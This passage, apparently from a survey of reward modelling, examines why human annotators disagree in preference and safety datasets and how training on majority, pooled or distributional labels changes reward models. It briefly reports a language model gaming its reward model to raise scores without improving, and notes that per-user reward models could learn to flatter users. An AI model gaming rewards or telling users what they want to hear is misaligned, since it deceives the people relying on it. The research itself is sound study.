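Experts and the public can also apply different standards. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, describe 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A trust-and-safety expert labelled each conversation, and 104 US raters, recruited for a balance of age, gender and race, judged all 350. The expert and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. On 30% only the expert said unsafe, and on 4% only the majority did. The experts also wrote the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have recognised violations that the raters missed, or they may have been stricter. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincerely held differences from raters' errors.

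The researchers had already removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Such filters are sensible, but a rater who consistently applies a strict rule can look much like one who isn't reading. Expert C, for example, gave every response nearly the same mark for boundaries.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) used these ratings and those from a larger companion set to study how raters' backgrounds affect their judgments. In one conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% judged this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. With groups this small, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points, and Homan and colleagues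 chose the conversation as an illustration.

Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference when the other characteristics were held constant, but combinations of the two did. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to raise concerns.

The study's statistical model attributed 28% to 30% of the variation in ratings to raters' backgrounds and the phase of data collection together. The share due to background alone is unclear from this figure, because phase had the largest effect and the phases used different raters and partly different conversations. A model with only a term for each rater and each conversation explained 59% of the variation, and adding background and phase raised this to 60%. Background therefore added little to what the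 researchers could learn from each rater's own record.

In studies of other tasks, raters' backgrounds explained even less of the variation. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets of subjective judgements, such as whether a post is toxic or an email polite. Raters' demographics, and in some datasets their attitudes and habits, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. Similar variables explained 72% of the variation in Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election. About 25% to 70% of the variation in the ten datasets came from neither the text nor the background variables. Hu and Collier suggest that some of it could come from personality or life experience, which the datasets did not record.

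Information about people explains some, but not all, of the variation in their responses. In *iNews* (2025), a dataset of people's emotional reactions to news, the content of the news explained 13.1% of the variation in how strongly people reacted. Adding a detailed set of personal variables raised that to 28.6%, and giving each person a separate term raised it to 31.7%. The personal variables therefore accounted for most of the difference between people in how strongly they generally reacted. More than two-thirds of the variation remained unexplained, including any differences in how particular people reacted to particular stories.

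The choice of annotators can change the majority label even when group membership explains little of the variation in their answers. If 36% of one group and 70% of an equally large group call something unsafe, group membership explains only about 12% of the variation, because people within each group disagree so much. But a majority vote would label it safe in the first group and unsafe in the second.

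All these percentages describe ratings of single items. They can't be applied to pairwise labels, because an annotator's background changes a pairwise choice only if it affects which of the two answers they rank higher. The best evidence on that comes from PRISM, where participants began a conversation by rating replies from up to four models to the same message, which let Kirk and colleagues rank the 21 models. Some models' positions differed widely between groups of participants. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, another rose seven in Africa, and a third fell four in the US. The rankings also changed with the topic and differed noticeably between random samples of 100 people, so some of these shifts may be due to what people discussed or to chance.

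Kirk and colleagues also found that people's preferences differed even when they asked almost the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. In the US sample, even the model that people chose most often was the favourite in only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four replies.

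### When both answers would do

Two annotators can choose opposite answers even if neither thinks the other answer is bad. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that recording a single winner hides this, using the example of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A reward model trained to prefer 1957 would learn to treat 1963 as a mistake.

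One study measured how often people find more than one AI response acceptable. It used 107 value-laden prompts drawn from topics in Malaysian online discussion, such as showing solidarity with Gaza at work and using Malay in a private company. For each prompt, three of the study's 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three AI responses as acceptable or not acceptable, and could accept as many as they liked. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one response. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants.

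Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, two or more responses would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts, close to the 79% observed. The 79% is therefore evidence that participants often accepted responses, but not that they recognised several valid points of view. The instructions probably encouraged acceptance by telling participants that there was no single correct answer. Some of the participants' written reasons do support the researchers' interpretation. For the question about Gaza, for instance, the favourite response gave practical advice, and the runner-up balanced moral principle against career obligations.

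"Acceptable" is a lower standard than "better", so two answers can both be acceptable while nearly everyone prefers one of them, and a developer would want to know that. But Chua and colleagues are right that a forced choice always produces a winner, even when annotators see nothing wrong with the loser. Asking whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which is better, shows whether annotator 2 would have been content with the long necklace answer or thinks nobody should have to read it. The preference labels alone look the same in both cases.

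### Noise or legitimate difference

Standard reward model training treats every split as noise, which is more defensible than its critics usually allow. Annotators can disagree often without having different tastes. Four annotators who each had an 84% chance of picking the better answer would split on half of all pairs, more than the 39% that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref. In the one small test where people judged the same AI answers again after three days, they repeated only 68% of their choices. Annotators' backgrounds predict their individual judgements poorly. Someone who reads a split pair afterwards can nearly always find a reason for the disagreement, just as participants in choice-blindness experiments found reasons for choices they had not made.

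Zhang and colleagues report that over 75% of splits are influenced by things on which sensible people differ, such as length and format. Random error also can't easily explain why Expert C gave the same mark 332 times and could give a reason for it. It doesn't fit the hate-speech experiment either, in which detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. Annotators there could evidently judge carefully, so much of their disagreement without guidelines must have come from using different criteria.

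The best way to tell whether annotators split over length because of taste or noise would be to check whether each annotator leans the same way across many pairs. If the cause is taste, annotators who chose the longer answer unusually often on half of their pairs should also do so on the other half, whereas if it is noise, they should be no more likely to do so than anyone else. MultiPref could support this test if its labels identify the annotators, because each of them judged about 200 pairs. With 100 pairs in each half, the share of longer answers that someone chose would have a standard error of about five percentage points, small enough to distinguish a person who picks them 65% of the time from one who picks them 40%.

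A stable preference can still rest on a mistake. Someone who always chooses the longer answer because they assume it is more accurate might drop that preference if they knew which answer contained an error. To call a disagreement between annotators legitimate, a developer needs to know that it would remain if they judged the pair again and if their mistaken assumptions were corrected.

### Finding the cause of one split pair

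A project can test for these causes in turn. The order matters, because each step removes an explanation that would confuse the next.

An investigation of a disagreement starts by having the annotators judge the pair again before anyone asks for their reasons, because people who have defended a choice may feel bound to it. One repeat is weak evidence, and similar pairs provide more. Annotators 1 and 2 could judge the necklace pair again after two weeks, along with ten other pairs in which the question offers two options and one answer is long and the other short. Someone choosing at random would pick the short answer nine or more times out of ten only about 1% of the time. If annotator 2 picks it nine times and annotator 1 picks it twice, carelessness is an unlikely explanation for their disagreement.

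Next, each annotator gives a reason, which the project treats as a guess to test. Annotator 2 says that the long answer buries the point. An editor cuts it to 100 words, keeping the list of factors, and annotator 2 compares the new version with the short answer. If annotator 2 prefers the edited answer, length was the problem. If not, the objection may be that a list of factors doesn't answer the question. Annotator 1 says that the list helps someone who doesn't know what to look for. The edited version tests that too, because it is shorter but keeps the list.

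Someone then checks the facts in both answers, ideally a person who knows about jewellery and has no time limit. If the long answer claimed that silver never tarnishes, for example, the project would tell both annotators and ask them to choose again. If annotator 1 switched, the two had disagreed because only one of them had noticed the error. If annotator 1 still chose the long answer, the two annotators give different weight to the error.

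The fourth step is to specify the prompt. "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" leaves out who is asking and what they need. The project team can write two fuller versions, one from a person in a shop who wants a quick answer, and one from a person who knows nothing about jewellery and has a week to decide. The annotators then judge the original pair under each version. If both choose the short answer for the hurried shopper and the long one for the other person, they disagreed before because they had imagined different people. The versions should not add details such as "she only wears silver", because then both answers would be wrong and the comparison would not test anything.

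If the annotators still disagree, each one says separately whether each answer is acceptable. This step comes last because an undetected error or a misread prompt would affect that judgment.

| What the project finds | Likely cause of the split | What to do with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's choices change from one session to the next | Unstable judgement | Record that annotator as having no clear preference |
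| One annotator switches after learning of an error | A missed error | Correct the label and look for the same error in other pairs |
| The two agree once the prompt says who is asking | An underspecified prompt | Keep the fuller prompts, each with its own label |
| Both stand by their choices and accept both answers | A difference in taste | Keep both labels and note that either answer would do |
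| Both stand by their choices and one rejects the other's answer | A difference in standards | Have the developer decide which standard applies, and write it down |

For the necklace pair, the fourth result seems most likely if the question stays the same, and the third seems most likely if it changes. Neither result would mean that annotator 1 or annotator 2 was wrong.

It would be too expensive to test how annotators respond to changes in the question, the answer or the facts in front of them for every split pair, since a dataset the size of MultiPref would have about 3,900. A random sample of 100 would estimate the share of splits due to each cause to within about ten percentage points. These estimates would be based on what annotators did when something was changed, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated the shares by reading pairs.

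## Training a reward model on labels that disagree

Suppose five annotators judge the necklace pair. Three choose the long answer, A, and two choose the short answer, B. A developer who trains on all five labels asks the reward model to minimise

−3 log P − 2 log(1 − P)

where P is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to A. The minimum is at P = 3/5, and the score gap that produces it is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.41. At that gap, the three labels for A push the scores apart exactly as hard as the two labels for B push them together.

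The more common practice is to replace the five labels with one majority label, which records only that A won. The loss is then −log P, which keeps falling as the reward gap between A and B widens. The gap stops growing only when training ends or when updates from other pairs, which change the same weights, counteract it. A 3–2 split and a 5–0 vote for A produce the same label, and so the same loss at any given gap.

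Keeping all the labels doesn't guarantee that the language model will reflect the split, because a weak penalty in reinforcement learning magnifies score gaps. If both answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a score gap of 0.41 makes A about 58 times as likely as B.

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so no single pair shows a split. But the reward model scores answers by features that recur across pairs, so if 60% of the labels on many pairs like the necklace pair favour the long answer, the gap between the two scores is still about 0.41.

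Sun and Shen derive the Bradley–Terry formula from annotators who always give the same answer to the same pair. Each annotator adds a private bias to an answer's shared score and picks the answer with the higher total. If the biases are independent and the differences between them follow a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. So the formula allows for fixed opinions, provided that an annotator's bias on one pair is unrelated to their bias on the next, which isn't the case for an annotator who consistently prefers short answers.

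### Dropping contested pairs and discounting stray labels

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a pipeline in which three annotators judge each pair and the developer discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. Three people choosing between two answers can only reach 100% or 67% agreement, so this rule removes every pair that isn't unanimous. If any two annotators agree 73% of the time, the rule discards about 40% of pairs. The guide lists a price of $2 to $5 per comparison, so each surviving pair costs roughly $10 to $25, counting the discarded pairs.

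The surviving pairs overstate how much people agree. If 69% of people prefer the long necklace answer, three annotators will be unanimous about the pair 36% of the time, and in 92% of those cases they will all choose the long one. The short answer wins only 8% of the unanimous cases, though 31% of people prefer it. Dropping a pair does little harm when the two answers are equally good or an annotator slipped. But the reward model will still have to score answers to contested prompts during reinforcement learning, without having trained on the pairs that were dropped.

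Christiano and colleagues kept the labels but changed the formula for P, the predicted probability that a person prefers one clip to the other. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so they replaced P with 0.05 + 0.9P. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of making a mistake, even when one clip is far better than the other.

The 10% allowance for random answering mainly affects stray labels on clear pairs. If the scores are 4 apart and one label contradicts them, that label pulls the scores together with a strength of 0.98 under the standard formula and 0.24 with the allowance. The allowance hardly matters on a 3–2 split, where the fitted gap is 0.45 instead of 0.41. It also doesn't distinguish mistakes from sincere minority preferences. If 5% of annotators always prefer B, the formula counts all of their labels as random answers, and the gap grows as if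 everyone had chosen A.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating how attentive each user is and training only on the attentive users' labels. Users compare answers from two models, one of which is stronger. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answers more often than people who click without reading, so the method estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices. However, someone who prefers the weaker model's style would look inattentive.

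*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* weights noisy preference data to suit a chosen target dataset. This avoids a single rule for which labels to keep, but whoever chooses the target also decides which side the reward model should learn from when annotators disagree.

### Majority labels against all labels

In theory, keeping every label should help. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) shows that graded labels, such as a 60% vote share, make a reward model less prone to fitting noise, as long as the grades are right on average.

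Zhang and colleagues compared training on the majority label with training on every annotator's label. They trained reward models both ways from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, then tested each model against all the labels on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. On MultiPref, the majority-label model predicted 66.3% of the labels and the all-label model 64.8%. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%. With samples of this size, neither difference means much.

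Training on all the labels made the model less confident on every kind of pair, but the researchers wanted it to be less confident only where people disagreed. On MultiPref pairs where the annotators agreed, the average probability the model gave its preferred answer was 0.79 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on all labels.

They didn't get one. The clearest figures come from a model that learned to predict HelpSteer2's averaged ratings from 1 to 5:

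| HelpSteer2 pairs | Average gap between the two predicted ratings |
|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Annotators had strong, opposite preferences | 1.34 |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 0.86 |

The model favoured one answer on sharply divided pairs almost as strongly as on agreed ones. Bradley–Terry training moves the gap towards 0.41 on a pair whose split is in the training data. On a new pair, the model has to predict from the text alone that people will disagree, and training it to give each answer a single score does little to teach it that.

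Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared majority labels with vote shares on four datasets and found that neither was consistently more accurate. With MultiPref as training data, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% vs. 71.7%) but lower accuracy on PPE-P, a benchmark of human choices (57.1% vs. 59.3%). With HelpSteer3, vote shares gave higher accuracy on both. The gaps between reward scores were smaller with vote shares, as expected from the arithmetic.

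The difference was larger in reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a 1-billion-parameter language model, and a stronger reward model graded its answers. Training with the majority-label reward model soon made the answers worse, because the language model learned to raise its score without improving. Training with the vote-share model was less prone to this problem. This is a good reason to keep the split labels even if minority opinion doesn't matter, though the evidence comes from one small language model and an AI grader.

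In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated chatbot answers to gender-related prompts. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, fine-tuned seven models on them with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score how toxic the models' answers were.

| How they handled disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
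|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. Some of the effect must come from the amount of data, because raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, leaving only around 260 of the 1,761 in the unanimous set. Quantity can't explain why averaging the ratings beat taking the majority, since both give at most one label per answer. An average of 2, 3 and 5 reflects someone's strong objection, which a majority rating may not. But the test measures whether toxicity fell, which most raters would welcome, and not whether the models served people who disagreed.

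### Predicting a spread of scores

If everyone rates one answer 3 out of 5, while half of people rate another answer 1 and the other half rate it 5, both answers average 3. A distributional reward model is meant to distinguish them by predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of one number.

Zhang and colleagues built two kinds of reward model. One predicts the average and variance of people's scores for each answer, assuming those scores follow a normal distribution. It learns from graded choices, treating a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. The other predicts what share of people would give each rating from 1 to 5, and counts an answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

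They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each model detected disagreement among annotators. Given one random pair on which annotators strongly disagreed and one on which they agreed, AUROC is the probability that the model rates the first as more divided. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. For ordinary reward models, a small gap between the reward scores of the two responses in a pair counted as a sign of disagreement.

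| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier average-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' average-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
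| Zhang and colleagues' rating-share model | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The ordinary models did slightly worse than chance at detecting divided pairs. The best distributional models gained about 0.16 in AUROC on each dataset, and the average-and-variance model lost no accuracy. An AUROC of 0.648 is modest. If a detector with that AUROC gives divided and undivided pairs scores that follow normal curves of equal width, and it is set to flag 20% of the undivided pairs, it would catch about 38% of the divided ones. HelpSteer2 annotators were strongly divided on about 15% of pairs, so only a quarter of the flagged pairs would be strongly divided. A developer could therefore use the detector to choose pairs to review, but not to decide which to discard.

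Zhang and colleagues used their model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to real user requests. They read the 50 prompts that the model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the AI judge scored the complying answer higher every time.

Distributional models can also make a system more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset, in which some annotators had been told to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The training data didn't record which instruction each annotator had followed. The researchers then had the models score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher. For the distributional models, they also tried a pessimistic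 score, the value at the bottom 1% of the predicted range.

| Training labels and score | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average and variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, average and variance, pessimistic score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
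| Both, predicted range, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, predicted range, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Harmful answers to jailbreaks score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so their scores vary widely and a pessimistic score marks them down. This suits safety but would be a poor rule for taste, because it would rank a poem that most people love and some hate below one that nobody minds. When the instruction given to each annotator is recorded, as it was here, the developer can train two reward models, one for each instruction, and choose how to combine them.

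*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also predicts a probability for each rating, and shows that Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every answer's scores follow one fixed single-peaked curve. Its model can give an answer's scores two peaks, one for each group of annotators. Its main results are gains in benchmark accuracy, which don't test whether the peaks match real groups of people.

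### How one score combines conflicting rankings

Giving each answer a single score has a more basic problem that more labels don't fix. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Every annotator is consistent, and annotators compare each pair equally often.

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C unanimously. A's average win rate is therefore (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6, B's is (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7 and C's is (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

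| Pair | Annotators choosing the first answer | Probability from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A reward model can rank answer B first even when a clear majority prefers A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when something hidden affects the choices, such as who made them, Bradley–Terry training with enough data ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. Voting theorists call this the Borda count.

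B is a defensible winner, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. But nobody decided to use the Borda count, and small decisions about the data change the result. A would have won if the developer had never sampled C, or if annotators had never compared B with C. If the developer had reduced each pair to its majority label, A would have beaten both rivals, and the language model could have learned to give A instead of B.

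People can also manipulate the Borda count by lying about their preferences. Suppose the 60% who like A best claim to prefer C to B. A's win rate stays at 0.6, B's falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A wins. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users voting on a public site might.

This matters little when the disagreement is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if the hidden influences are independent and vary in the same way for every answer, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average value to people. This result covers annotators who are merely tired or hurried.

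### How strongly each side cares

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose 80% of students each lose 1 point from reading about it and the other 20% each gain 10. The average student then gains 1.2 points. If the 20% gained only half a point instead, the average student would lose 0.7. The labels would be the same in both cases, with 80% favoring the answer that omits the grant.

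A binary label records which answer someone preferred but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone, even with unlimited data.

Distributional models have this problem too. On a single pair, a 60–40 split fits an average difference of 0.25 with a spread of 1 just as well as an average difference of 2.5 with a spread of 10. The first describes two similar answers, and the second describes people with strong, opposed views. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every average and every spread by the same number changes none of the predicted choices. Since annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt, which makes it hard to tell which prompts are the most divisive.

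Graded labels help set the scale. If three annotators find the long necklace answer slightly better, two find the short one much better, and "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", as in NVIDIA's weighting, the short answer wins 6 to 3. But any annotator can gain influence by exaggerating, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

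Fang and colleagues instead add two yes-or-no labels per answer, which amount to asking whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. The percentages of people who say yes to each are enough to work out the answer's average score and its spread. With the thresholds for acceptable and good set at 0 and 1 on the score scale, an answer that 84% of people find acceptable and 50% find good has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. An answer that 69% find acceptable and 50% find good also has an average of 1, but its spread is 2.

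However, their threshold labels came from other reward models and AI judges, not from people. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% to 80.4% for MultiPref and from 79.4% to 83.8% for HelpSteer3. On PPE-P, which measures agreement with human choices, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2% for MultiPref and rose from 60.9% to 61.4% for HelpSteer3. The large gains on RewardBench, with almost none on human choices, suggest that the reward model was partly learning the preferences of the AI judge. The method would be more convincing if people had answered the same two questions.

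### Separate scores for groups and individuals

When annotators want different things, a developer can record who made each choice and fit a separate score for each annotator. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulates one annotator who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee, then pools their choices without identifying who made them. The model fitted to the pooled choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator wanted. The researchers separated the two tastes without annotator identities in this toy example, but the same approach failed in a larger test with language models.

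Group models are the easiest way to use that information. Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. Training on women's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's. The gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority was larger, at 0.084, so the method of combining labels mattered more than whether they came from women or men. Agreement within each group was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. A "conservative" reward model therefore has to average over nearly as much disagreement as a model for everyone. GPT-4o-mini did the grading, so the study can't show whether conservatives would have liked the conservative model better.

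*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) accounts for variety within groups by modelling several perspectives in each group and combining their predictions into a distribution for the population. It uses personas to represent these perspectives, so they are a model's estimates of what such people think.

Someone also has to choose the groups. People belong to several groups at once, and combinations of groups can matter more than single ones, as Homan and colleagues found for safety ratings. Splitting Ali and colleagues' 5,475 toxicity ratings by gender, politics and ethnicity, with two categories of each, would leave fewer than 700 ratings per group on average. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats the choice of whose values to include as a question of governance, to be answered with input from the people affected. One example it gives is Collective Constitutional AI, which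 drew a model's principles from public deliberation.

Training a separate reward model for each person avoids having to choose groups, but it requires far more data from each person. Ali and colleagues' participants rated only five answers each. An estimate of how often a person picks the longer answer has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five choices and 3.5 points with 200. At $2 to $5 per comparison, 200 choices cost $400 to $1,000 per person. Product users give their choices for free, but a reward model fitted to one user could also learn to reward telling that user what they want to hear.

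Even with good scores for each group, a developer has to decide which group's score to use when the user's group is unknown. A max-min objective trains the language model to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, so a majority can't outvote everyone else. Chua and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method of this kind. Zhang and colleagues point out that the early max-min and personalised methods relied on simulated disagreements, whose features and frequencies the researchers had chosen.

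Max-min compares scores between groups, but under Bradley–Terry, pairwise labels only determine the differences between scores within each group. Suppose one group scores the long necklace answer 1 and the short one 0, and the other group scores them the other way round. Max-min then gives each answer half the time. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores doesn't change its predicted choices, but the first group is now always worse off, so max-min gives the long answer every time. To compare groups, the developer needs a common zero, such as the point at which people call an answer acceptable.

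*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes three ways a model can serve different people without a combined score. Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable answers, so a reply about the necklace might give a short recommendation and then the factors to weigh. Steerable pluralism lets the user ask for one perspective. Distributional pluralism matches the proportions in the population, so the model would give the long answer to 60% of people who ask and the short one to 40%, regardless of which answer each person wanted. That might suit a survey simulation, but it would make little sense for customers.

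### Matching the method to the cause

No single treatment suits every split. A project that has investigated a sample of its disagreements can choose by cause.

| Cause of the disagreement | Training method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and careless clicking | Keep all labels, allow for random answers, and give careless annotators less weight | Can discount a sincere minority |
| Two equally good answers | Keep all labels, including ties | Adds little information about which features people like |
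| An error that some annotators missed | Correct the label before training | Needs an expert to check |
| An underspecified prompt | Add the missing context to the prompt and label each version separately | Useless if real users leave the context out |
| Different tastes | Keep all labels and annotator identities, and use individual scores where there is enough data | Thin data for most people |
| Different standards, as with refusals | Write a rule and relabel, or train a separate reward model for each standard | Someone has to choose or combine the standards |
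| A minority with much more at stake | Collect strength or acceptability labels | People can exaggerate |

The necklace pair falls under taste or an underspecified prompt, and a majority label would be the worst choice for either. If a project doesn't yet know why its annotators disagree, storing every label with an anonymous annotator number is safest, because a developer can compute the majority later but can't recover the individual labels from it. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 only because the datasets' creators still had the individual labels, which the public versions had left out.
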